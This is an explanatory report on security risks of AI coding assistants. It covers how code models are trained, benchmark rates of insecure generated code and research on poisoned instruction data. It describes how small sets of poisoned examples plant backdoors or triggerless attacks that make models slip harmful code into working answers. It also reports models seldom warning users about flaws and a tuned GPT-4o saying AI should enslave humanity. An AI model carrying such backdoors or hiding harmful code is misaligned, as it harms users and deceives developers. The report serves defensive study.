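# Security risks of building AI coding assistants into software, and defences against poisoned instruction data

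## How does a code model get from training data into a software product?

A coding assistant is a product that writes, completes or edits program code at a user's request. It runs on a code model, which is a large language model (a program that predicts text one fragment at a time) whose training data includes a great deal of source code. The assistant and the model often come from different companies. The company that builds the assistant may have no way to see the model's training data, and its product can inherit faults that the company did not introduce.

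*Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency for large-scale IT systems, traces the history of code completion back about thirty years to Microsoft's IntelliSense, which completed names by following the grammar of the programming language. The shift to language models came in 2020 with IntelliCode Compose, a completion tool trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. GitHub Copilot arrived in 2021, and chat windows followed. Since early 2025, attention has moved to agents, which are products that take a task in plain language, then read and edit files, run commands and look things up over many steps.

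Most working programmers now seem to use such tools every week, though the exact share is uncertain. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports the highest figure. Of more than 15,000 professional developers who answered between May and July 2026, 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it also set regional quotas and reweighted the answers for factors including familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), also from Stack Overflow, reports that 73% of respondents who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

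Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In its late-April poll of 1,100 people, 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% a year earlier. A few weeks cannot explain the gap between 59% and 90%. JetBrains counted only people in coding jobs, while the April poll included students, executives and academic researchers, and respondents may not all mean the same thing by "agent". Stack Overflow's respondents are also volunteers recruited mainly through its own channels, and it reworded its question about AI use in 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), so comparisons with earlier years are uncertain.

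A few products account for much of this use. In the JetBrains sample, 39% used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot and 16% OpenAI's Codex. Most users keep some check on the output. 48% told Stack Overflow that they trust the output when they can easily verify it, and in the April poll 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself.

### From raw text to a model that follows instructions

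Qwen3-Coder-Next is a good example because Alibaba's Qwen Team described its training stage by stage in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its 80 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Developers of open-weight models usually do not release the training data.

Training begins with pretraining. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Qwen3-Coder-Next started from a pretrained general model. The team then trained it on trillions more tokens, mostly chosen for code, in a stage it calls mid-training. The data included source files from GitHub in 370 programming languages, about 600 billion tokens of whole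 repositories, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with the bug reports behind them, and pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A larger Qwen model had first rewritten the web pages into tidy text, which raised the score on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, from 54.4 to 63.1.

These stages produce a base model, which has been trained on a lot of code but follows instructions poorly. When given a request, it may answer, or it may write a second request, as if continuing a list of exercises.

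Instruction tuning deals with this by training the model further on pairs of an instruction and a desired answer. Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024), in *Double Backdoored*, give a typical instruction: "Write a Python function to calculate the factorial of a number." A suitable answer to go with it would be:

```python
def factorial(n):
    if n < 0:
        raise ValueError("n must not be negative")
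    result = 1
    for k in range(2, n + 1):
        result *= k
    return result
```

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, write the training objective as the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}(i, o) = -\log P(o \mid i) = -\sum_{t} \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $o$ is the answer, $o_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $o_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before that token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this sum, called the loss. A token adds about 0.01 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.99, about 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so the tokens the model was least likely to write influence training the most.

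The training target is whatever answer is in the file, and the formula doesn't measure whether that answer is correct or safe. He and colleagues give the example of a function that generates an RSA encryption key, for which the recommended length is at least 2,048 bits. That one number determines whether the code is secure, but the loss treats it like any other part of the answer. In their collection of paired secure and insecure programs, the differing parts make up about 9% of the tokens on average.

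For the tuning stage, the Qwen Team used in-house data, recorded runs of agents on coding tasks, and questions and answers based on documentation, which it filtered for working code and for security. It also had a simulated user run the proposed code and commands, and discarded answers that did not work. This is similar to dynamic analysis, in which security engineers run code in an isolated environment to see what it does. However, a check for whether code works will still pass working code that also does something else. The team then trained separate specialists, for web development and other kinds of work, and distilled them into one model by training it to imitate them all. It also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts succeed. Finally, it published the base and instruction-tuned versions for download.

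### Why a few thousand examples change so much

The tuning set is tiny beside the pretraining corpus. In Hossen and colleagues' experiments, 162 examples made up 1% of the instruction data, so the whole set held roughly 16,000. The computing can also be cheap. In *SERA* (2026), researchers at Ai2, a nonprofit institute, report training a 32-billion-parameter coding agent for about $2,000 using only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers as in the formula above.

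The likely reason is that tuning adds little knowledge. According to the Qwen Team, the model acquires much of its knowledge earlier, and tuning "reshapes" that knowledge into instruction-following. A base model can already write a factorial function, and its training text included many pages where an answer follows a question, but it has no consistent tendency to answer. Ten thousand pairs on ten thousand subjects change the parameters in many different ways, but the changes that teach their shared form, a request followed by an answer, add up. The model uses the same parameters for every request, so the new tendency carries over to requests that aren't in the data.

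The same property helps anyone who alters the data, because a small group of examples that agree on some point can teach the model that point. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that even without an attacker, entirely benign examples can weaken the safety training of an instruction-tuned model. It is hard to predict how much a given set of examples will change a given model. In their tests, attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size.

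Pretraining and instruction tuning are also no longer as separate as the standard account in 2024 described. The Qwen Team mixed a small amount of instruction data into mid-training, and used its larger model to write question-and-answer pairs from web pages for the same stage. Such pairs can therefore shape a model before instruction tuning begins.

### Where the pairs come from and who can alter them

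People can write the pairs by hand. This is slow, but few people can tamper with the result: the writers, the staff or contractors who handle the files, and anyone who breaks into the company's storage.

A commit is a recorded change to a project, usually with a message about its purpose, so it already resembles an instruction and an answer. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish one, so training data collected from commits can include code from any member of the public. In one study, He and colleagues started with hundreds of millions of GitHub commits, used keywords and other rough signs to pick out likely security fixes, and then used static analysis (checking code for known flaws without running it) to keep the commits that did fix something. GPT-4 wrote the instruction for each example. Whether a commit reaches a training set depends on the collector's filters. The filters in this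 study were strict because the researchers wanted security examples, but a collector who wants general coding examples has no particular reason to run the same checks.

Another model can write the pairs, and much current data is made this way. The supplier of that model then has influence over the result, and so does whoever wrote the text it works from. The Qwen Team generated its question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl documents, and told the model to produce nothing when a document was too poor. In principle, then, someone who writes an ordinary web page could influence the training data, though only through a model and some quality filters.

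Developers also download ready-made collections. The Qwen Team generated about 800,000 coding tasks by building on public projects such as SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. Maintainers can alter a public collection, and so can contributors whose additions they accept and anyone who takes over an account. Collections also include data from one another, so a developer who downloads one may not know who or what wrote a particular pair.

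Li and colleagues describe three kinds of access an attacker might have besides control over training data: editing the model's parameters directly, publishing a tampered adapter (a small add-on file of parameters that users merge into a model), and uploading examples through a company's fine-tuning service. Control over some of the training data is the most common assumption in the research they survey.

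### From model to product

To use a trained model, somebody has to run its parameter file on a computer and build software around it. The simplest arrangement is an editor extension that sends the code around the cursor to the model and shows the reply as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Qwen3-Coder-Next suits this use because its training included filling in a missing passage from the text on either side, and the Qwen Team supplies a small server program that converts the model's output into the format autocomplete tools expect.

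A command-line agent turns the model's output into actions on the user's machine. The agent program sends the model the task, along with instructions and some of the project's files. The model generates a request, such as to read another file or run the tests. The program carries out the request, subject to any approvals the product requires, and sends back the result. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

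Some applications run generated code themselves. For example, a manager might type a question about sales into a data-analysis tool, which has a model write a short program, runs it and displays a chart. The manager never sees the code and could not judge it. Hossen and colleagues give the growing number of such applications as a reason to worry about tampered models, since there is no longer a programmer who might notice something odd.

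In all of these, the vendor adds its own text around the user's request. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured 1,886 requests that five command-line agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode) sent to their models across successive releases. The study looked at the first request of a session, before any reply from the main model, and sorted the vendor's text into behavioural directives, contextual information and structural text. A vendor can change how its product behaves by rewriting this text, without changing the model.

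How well a model works also depends on the product it runs in. The Qwen Team found that training on runs recorded in one agent framework carried over only weakly to others. A test of the model alone, or of one product that uses it, is therefore an uncertain guide to how it will behave in a different product. A single product can also offer several models. eu-LISA notes that GitHub Copilot lets the user choose among models from several companies.

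### The vocabulary of poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately altering some training examples to change how the trained model behaves. It can produce a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the input. That cue is the trigger. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A trigger need not be a word or phrase; Li and colleagues count long templates, themes and cues that work across languages among the forms in the literature. Triggerless poisoning works on ordinary requests of some kind, with no added cue. (The border is fuzzy. A backdoor whose trigger is a theme behaves much like triggerless poisoning of all requests on that theme.)

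The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so 162 altered examples out of about 16,200 is a rate of 1%. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. Researchers testing a backdoor measure success on requests that contain the trigger, so a model with an 80% success rate may still give no bad answers in everyday use.

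Poison detectors need different measures. Suppose a detector examines those 16,200 examples, 162 of which are poisoned, and flags 200, including 120 of the poisoned ones. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is 120/200, or 60%. Its recall, the share of poisoned examples that it flags, is 120/162, or 74%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.66 here. Accuracy would be nearly useless, because a detector that flagged nothing would still classify 99% of the examples correctly.

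In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction that someone has placed in material it reads, such as a comment in a file that an agent opens. This happens while the model is in use and does not change its parameters, whereas poisoning happens during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning and prompt injection as distinct attacks, and classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. An injection works only if the model reads its text, so a product can try to keep that text out or limit what the model can do after reading it. A backdoor is in the parameters, so it is copied whenever they are. One public repository can be used for both kinds of attack, since an agent may read a file there today and a collector may include the same file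 in next year's training data.

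## How often do coding assistants write insecure code when nobody has attacked them?

Models write a lot of insecure code without being attacked, and any insecure code caused by poisoning would have to stand out from it. When He and colleagues tested six open-weight models before any instruction tuning, with no attacker involved, between 33% and 45% of the programs contained the flaw being tested for. They attribute this to the pretraining data, which inevitably includes a lot of unsafe code. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of MD5, a function that programmers once used to protect stored passwords. It is no longer safe, but plenty of public code still calls it, so models learn to suggest it.

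### The early figures

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (written in 2021, published in 2022), which found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote in its tests were vulnerable. Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios, each chosen because a natural way of completing it might introduce a flaw listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the nonprofit MITRE's catalogue of software flaw types. Copilot produced 1,689 programs. The team checked most of them with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and some by hand.

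That rate applies to risky situations. Sandoval and colleagues report that a different team found certain flaws in only about 2% of Copilot's answers on HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises not about security. The two teams used different scanners, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions, because a function that sorts a list, for example, has few ways to be insecure.

In 2023 researchers at Meta released CyberSecEval, a larger automated benchmark. They searched open-source projects for insecure code with a static analysis tool, turned the results into prompts, and gave them to seven models. On average, about 30% of the suggestions were insecure. Veracode reported 45% in its own tests in 2025, but it chose the tasks and has a commercial interest in a high number because it sells code scanning.

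None of these tests required the code to work, so a model could score well by writing empty functions, which contain no vulnerabilities. The tests also relied mainly on static analysis, which flags some secure code as vulnerable and misses some real vulnerabilities.

### Tests that run the code and then attack it

Newer benchmarks run each program through functional tests and then try real exploits on it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing web backends, the server-side part of web applications. Its 392 tasks combine 28 application descriptions with 14 programming frameworks. An exploit might send the finished application a malicious database query or look for passwords stored without encryption. According to the benchmark's project page, 62% of the best model's solutions in the first results were wrong or insecure, and about half of all the correct solutions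 were insecure.

Scores have since risen. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, got 86.2% of the tasks right and 56.1% both right and secure, according to published results cited in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026). About a third of its working programs were therefore still vulnerable. Farinha also ran the newer Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code on the 28 scenarios, once in each of two frameworks. Exploits succeeded against 7 of 23 working programs in one framework and 6 of 24 in the other.

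Does the model not know how to write the secure version, or did nobody tell it that security mattered here? Farinha argues that part of the gap is the second kind of failure. When the prompt named the weaknesses that the exploits would look for, Opus 4.5's score for code that was both right and secure rose from 56.1% to 68.6% in the published results. No real user could supply that list in advance, so Farinha tried giving the model security requirements selected from a general manual. The share of working programs that resisted every exploit rose from 65% to 86%, but fewer programs worked, and the number that were both correct and secure went only from 17 to 18 out of 28. Some of the lost programs had been too strict for the tests. For example, one insisted on passwords of at least eight characters, while the test logged in with "pass1". (Farinha wrote the manual, and each run had a single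 attempt per task.)

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *A.S.E 2.0*. They collected 144 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects and cut out the vulnerable code, typically about ten lines. A model then had to write the missing code from a description of its purpose that named no attack or defence. If the project built and passed its functional tests, the team replayed a known exploit. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, first tried this with only the surrounding file as context. Their answers worked 56.9% of the time, but only 12.6% of all answers both worked and resisted the exploit, so nearly four in five working answers were exploitable.

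One task came from libjpeg-turbo, an image library whose GIF reader failed on images of zero width. The library's other image readers check for zero width and reject such files. GPT-5.4 wrote a GIF reader that passed every functional test, but when the model's input didn't include one of these checks, a zero-width GIF broke the reader in every run. When the input included the check from another reader, the model copied it and the code was safe in every run.

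The 12.6% comes only from places in code that human developers had already got wrong, since that is how a task qualified. It is therefore not a general rate for AI-written code, and it cannot show that models do worse than people. The secure rate was 16.2% for memory errors but only 2.0% for access control (who is allowed to do what), where the right answer usually depends on a rule specific to the project. When Yu and colleagues supplied the relevant safeguards along with the code an attack would pass through, the overall rate roughly doubled to 24.8%.

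Agents can search a project for such rules themselves. They produced more working code than the best simpler method for choosing project files, but their secure rate was within about a percentage point of that method's. The agents opened the code containing the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. Only 9% of their searches named a security concept, and most were for functional details such as a file format.

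*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another benchmark of this kind, with 98 scenarios from Alibaba's own software. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, lists others for C, C++ and Python and warns that the settings differ too much for direct comparison. All of these benchmarks measure rates under laboratory conditions. Tracing flaws in released software back to an AI tool is much harder.

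### The same model with different surroundings

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, changed the existing code to measure how much it matters. They built 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair require the same missing code. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project follows a secure pattern, such as checking the size of an input, and in the other it does not.

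The team tested five recent models as agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Every model did worse with insecure surroundings, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% secure to 42%. A prompt asking for good security practice helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 68% with insecure surroundings, compared with 100% with secure ones. The team counted an answer as working if the project built, which is a weaker check than running functional tests.

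The effect was far smaller when the agent did not need to read the existing code. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web backend in a folder next to unrelated code. When that code was insecure, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points on average, and when it was secure, the share rose by 4.4.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures. The five models rarely warned users about flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and three never did.

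This variation makes poisoned training data harder to detect. The surrounding code alone can move an unchanged model's secure rate on the same 20 tasks by 49 points. A small test may also miss a large change. Farinha calculated that a paired comparison on 28 tasks had about a 14% chance of detecting a difference of 12.5 points. A test of that size would probably miss an attack that shifted the model's overall rate by that much, although a larger test, or one aimed at the right kind of request, might do better.

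### Two early studies of programmers

A programmer who reads a suggestion can reject it, so the rate of insecure code from a model alone may be higher or lower than the rate in the finished program. Two early experiments randomly gave some participants an assistant and compared their code with everyone else's. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code. Sandoval and colleagues, who asked a similar question but used a different design, found little effect.

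| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students: 33 with the assistant, 14 without | 58, nearly all students: 29 with the assistant, 29 without |
| Assistant | OpenAI's Codex, in a separate window | Codex, as completions in the editor |
| Work | Five short, unrelated tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions of one shopping-list program in C |
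| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Main measure | Whether each answer was secure | Security flaws per line of code |

In Perry and colleagues' study, participants with an assistant gave secure answers less often than those without one on four of the five tasks. When asked to write a function that signs a message, 3% of the assisted participants gave a secure answer, compared with 21% of the unassisted participants. When asked to write one that adds a record to a database, 36% of the assisted participants wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. Only 7% of the unassisted participants made that mistake. Yet on every task, the assisted group rated its answers as more secure, on average, than the unassisted group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, people who gave insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more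 than those who gave secure ones did.

The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the abstract suggests. With all the tasks pooled, and after adjusting for experience and security training, the assistant's effect had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the same analysis, the effect was not significant for any single task after correction for multiple tests. This is not surprising with 14 people in the comparison group, and it doesn't mean there was no effect.

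The main result of Sandoval and colleagues is easy to misread. They concluded that assisted users produced critical bugs at a rate "no greater than 10% more than the control", but 10% was not an increase that they measured. It was the largest increase they were willing to tolerate. They used a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials for showing that a side effect is not much worse than before. If $\mu_1$ is the average number of flaws per line in the assisted group and $\mu_0$ is the average in the other group, the test tries to reject

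$$\mu_1 > 1.1\,\mu_0$$

The statistical test succeeded for severe flaws, with a p-value of 0.04, but the p-value was 0.06 when the team counted only functions that passed the basic tests. The assisted group's measured average was lower than the other group's.

Counting flaws per line of code makes the assisted group look slightly better because it wrote more lines, 281 on average against 248. Per compiling function, assisted users had slightly more severe flaws, at 2.21 compared with 2.09 for unassisted users.

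The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In Perry and colleagues' Python and JavaScript tasks, a secure answer often depended on knowing one thing, such as which signing library is safe. Codex tended to supply the unsafe option, and many participants accepted it. In the shopping-list program, most flaws were missing checks and memory errors, which students also make without an assistant. The assisted students wrote 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws. Perry and colleagues also found no clear difference on their single C task, which is consistent with this explanation.

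Codex is several generations old, and in both experiments a person handled every suggestion. Both results are therefore weak evidence about an agent that edits many files while its user does something else.

### Instruction data that makes a model safer

Ordinary instruction tuning improves security slightly. He and colleagues tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open-weight code model from Meta, on 33,000 ordinary coding examples, and the share of its programs without the target flaw rose from 57.0% to 66.6%. Their method, SafeCoder, adds a second set of examples in which each instruction has two working answers, one secure and one vulnerable. Suitable examples are scarce, and the team got only 465 from 145 million GitHub commits. Adding an older collection brought the total to 1,268.

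A program compares the two answers and marks the tokens that differ. Let $m_t$ be 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other. For the secure answer, SafeCoder uses the ordinary loss but counts only the marked tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, i)$$

For the vulnerable answer it uses what machine-learning researchers call an unlikelihood loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m_t \log\bigl(1 - P(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, i)\bigr)$$

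This loss is large when the model gives an unsafe token a high probability, so training pushes that probability down. In the earlier RSA example, the secure key is 2,048 bits long and the vulnerable one is 1,024. If we treat the number as a single token, the loss is about 2.3 when the model gives 1,024 a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 when it gives it a probability of 0.1. The training program draws examples from both sets in random order and applies the ordinary loss to the ordinary examples.

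To test the result, the team had each model write 100 programs for each of 60 scenarios and used CodeQL to look for the target flaw. These are the percentages of secure programs for three of the six models:

| Model | Before tuning | After ordinary tuning | After tuning with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 |

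The method reduced general ability only slightly. CodeLlama-7B solved 35.9% of the HumanEval exercises on the first try, against 36.8% after ordinary tuning. Removing either unusual part of the method lowered StarCoder-1B's secure rate, to 79.9% when training used every token instead of just the marked ones, and to 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss.

The improvement did not reliably extend to types of flaw missing from the training set. On these flaws, CodeLlama-7B went from 49.3% with ordinary tuning to 50.4% with SafeCoder, and StarCoder-1B got worse, from 61.4% to 57.4%. Only Mistral-7B clearly improved among the four models in this test. SafeCoder seems to have taught most of these models to avoid the flaws in the training set more than to write secure code in general.

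He et al. acknowledge that someone could misuse their techniques to train a model to write unsafe code. Their results suggest how large the effect could be, since the secure rate rose by more than 20 points in every model even though the ordinary data was 5 or 12 times as large as the security data.

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortage of real examples by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write new ones from MITRE's descriptions of 44 types of flaw. In one version of the method, the models wrote vulnerable code and then repaired it, and 856 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code passed checks by two static analysis tools. In the other version, the models wrote only secure code, producing 15,600 examples for about $224.

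The larger set worked better on the team's own benchmark, which again used CodeQL. It raised CodeLlama-7B's secure rate from 47.6% to 69.8%, compared with 60.6% for the version tuned with SafeCoder. The advantage seems to come from the set's size, because about 860 secure-only examples did roughly as well as the 856 pairs. The paper reports relative improvements, which look bigger than the absolute ones. Its average gain of 28.5% across four models is about 14 percentage points.

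CodeQL had also helped to filter the training data, which could have inflated these scores. Li, Rabbi and colleagues therefore used a second benchmark, CWEval, which runs the code and tests both function and security. On CWEval, CodeLlama-7B rose from 8.9% to 22.9% and Mistral-7B from 12.5% to 18.3%, while the other two models gained at most 1.3 points. SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B, which had done well in its developers' tests, scored 7.1%, lower than the untuned model.

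## What has research shown that poisoned instruction data can do?

Research on poisoned code models began with autocomplete tools, several years before assistants commonly took plain-language requests. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) added poisoned files to the training data of two code completers, one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other on Pythia, the design behind a Microsoft editor extension. They wanted to make each tool suggest an insecure option wherever a programmer has to choose a security setting. One such option is ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in data because it turns identical blocks of input into identical blocks of output.

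Poisoning raised the share of test files in which the GPT-2 completer ranked ECB first from 0% to 100%. For an obsolete version of SSL, a protocol for encrypted connections, the share rose from 2.2% to 90.5%. The effect was weaker on Pythia, which ranked the obsolete SSL version first in 39.5% of files and ECB first in none. Neither tool got worse at its ordinary work. The GPT-2 completer included the programmer's actual choice in its top five suggestions about 93% of the time, both before and after poisoning. When the team tried to confine the attack to one project's files, it affected other files too. In the GPT-2 tests, ECB came first in 49.5% of the targeted files and 22.0% of the others.

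In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested models that write several lines at a time. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned, and gave it ten tries at each test prompt. When the insecure code was visible in the poisoned files, the model produced the intended flaw at least once for 41.9% of the relevant prompts, averaged over four types of flaw. With a version of the attack designed to be harder to find in the data, the figure was 20.4%. The team then doubled the training set but kept the same 160 poisoned files, halving their share of the data. The two figures fell only slightly, to 36.3% and 20.0%. In these experiments the number of poisoned files seems to have mattered more than their share, though 160,000 files is a small set compared with what a large developer uses.

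*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack, CodeBreaker, whose poisoned files and resulting suggestions both passed static analysis and checks by language models.

All three attacks linked an insecure suggestion to the code around the cursor. A model that follows instructions writes a whole program from a plain-language request, so an attacker might link a bad answer to the request's topic. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks triggered by a fixed string from those triggered by a concept, such as any text about politics. The completion attacks replaced a secure choice with an insecure one, but a whole program can do everything the user asked for and also contain harmful code.

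### Harmful code inside working answers

Hossen and colleagues tested this on three families of open-weight code models: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2. They tuned each model on 16,393 Python examples from a public collection. In the poisoned examples, the answer did what was asked but also included code that would harm the user's system, for instance by letting an outsider in.

The team tried two attacks. The triggerless attack targeted ordinary requests about managing an operating system, such as handling files or processes. The backdoor attack could affect any coding request that contained a fixed trigger phrase. The team tested the triggerless models on 200 new requests of the targeted kind, and the backdoored models on the 164 HumanEval problems with the trigger added. Each model answered every request ten times, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer was malicious.

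These results, in percent, are for the smallest model in each family. The last three columns give the share of HumanEval problems the model solved on the first try.

| Model | Attack success, triggerless (162 poisoned examples) | Attack success, backdoor (81 poisoned examples) | HumanEval, clean model | HumanEval, triggerless poisoning | HumanEval, backdoored model without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
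| CodeLlama 7B | 86.7 | 86.3 | 41.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.5 | 81.7 | 58.6 | 56.5 | 59.5 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 84.9 | 76.9 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 45.2 |

Ordinary coding ability barely changed, so a developer who ran only general coding tests would have had no reason to suspect the poisoning. One HumanEval problem is worth about 0.6 points, so the largest drop in the table was three or four problems. StarCoder2 lost more with the trigger present, 3.8 points or about six problems, after the team had disabled the harmful code. On requests outside the attack's target, the poisoned models gave malicious answers at most about 1% of the time, similar to the clean models' 0.5% to 1.2%.

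The attack probably took so few examples because the models could already write this kind of code, so they only had to learn from the poisoned data when to write it. When the team openly asked the clean models to add something malicious to their answers, the models did so 57% to 81% of the time.

### What a rate of 1% means

The 162 triggerless examples made up about 1% of the training set, and the 81 backdoor examples about 0.5%. The model trained on the full set three times, so backdoor examples made up 243 of the roughly 49,000 answers it trained on. Success rose with the share of poisoned examples. The triggerless attack worked at least 60% of the time on every model when that share was 0.5%, and more than 94% of the time when it was 5%, or about 820 examples.

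These percentages can mislead, because a model's answer to a request depends mostly on the examples that resemble the request. Suppose that $m_c$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones concern the same kind of request, $c$. A model that reproduced the proportions in its data would then give a bad answer to such a request with probability

$$P(\text{bad} \mid c) = \frac{m_c}{m_c + n_c}$$

If 162 bad answers are scattered at random over the whole set, they make up about 1% of the examples for every kind of request. If they all concern one subject with only 40 clean examples, they make up 80% of the examples on that subject (162 of 202), but still only 1% of the whole set. When Hossen and colleagues scattered the bad answers at random, following an earlier method called AutoPoison, the success rate was 1.0% or lower on all three models, about the same as with no attack.

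The formula can't be the whole explanation. The team also adapted another earlier attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, to target any request for Python code, with all the clean examples in other languages. According to the formula, this should have worked on every model, but it succeeded 70.2% of the time on CodeLlama, 2.1% on DeepSeek-Coder and 5.6% on StarCoder2. The wording and variety of the poisoned examples probably matter too, and the three models evidently differ in ways nobody has explained.

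### How far the result reaches

The largest models in the study had 34 billion parameters. Size had no consistent effect on the backdoor. The larger DeepSeek-Coder was more vulnerable than the smaller one, but the larger StarCoder2 was less vulnerable than its smaller version. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and the team tuned them by training small sets of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged. They tested only Python, and did not check whether the behaviour would survive later safety training, which many commercial models go through.

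The main experiments also made the harmful code easy to find. To simplify the analysis, the team put it at the end of each answer between fixed markers, which the poisoned models usually copied. In less conspicuous versions, triggerless attacks succeeded 62% to 83% of the time across seven models, and backdoor attacks 38% to 95%. Coding scores often fell further in the backdoor versions, and CodeLlama 7B dropped from 41.5% to 32.9% in one of them. The team attributes this to the way it disabled the harmful code before running the tests, which could break the rest of the program.

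Hossen and colleagues describe the malicious samples as "readily detectable" even in these versions, and a simple filter on the training data cut the attacks' success rate to below 5%. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers call an attack stealthy either because the poison is hard to detect or because there is very little of it. Only the second reason clearly applies to the attacks by Hossen and colleagues.

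Using GPT-3.5 as the judge adds some uncertainty. GPT-3.5 was told to label answers malicious if they ran arbitrary system commands, among other things, and a legitimate answer to a question about managing an operating system may well run some. But the success rates after filtering also came from GPT-3.5's judgments, so such mistakes probably account for only a few percentage points.

No programmers took part, so the success rates measure only how often a model wrote harmful code, not how often a person would have accepted it. A programmer who read the answer might have noticed a passage unrelated to the request, but if an application ran the generated code immediately, nobody would have had the chance to read it first.

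The study is therefore good evidence that someone who can place about a hundred examples in a small, unfiltered tuning set can make a model add harmful code to particular kinds of answers, and that general coding tests will show little sign of the change. It is much weaker evidence about how likely this is to happen to a commercial model.

### When insecure code changes more than the code

Hossen and colleagues looked for harm only in the code their models wrote. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on insecure code can also change how a model behaves in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned, roughly, when its behaviour conflicts with its developer's intentions, often in harmful ways. *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

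Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on insecure code and asked it questions on other subjects. The training set held 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a vulnerability (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). According to a Japanese press notice from Nature Asia, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

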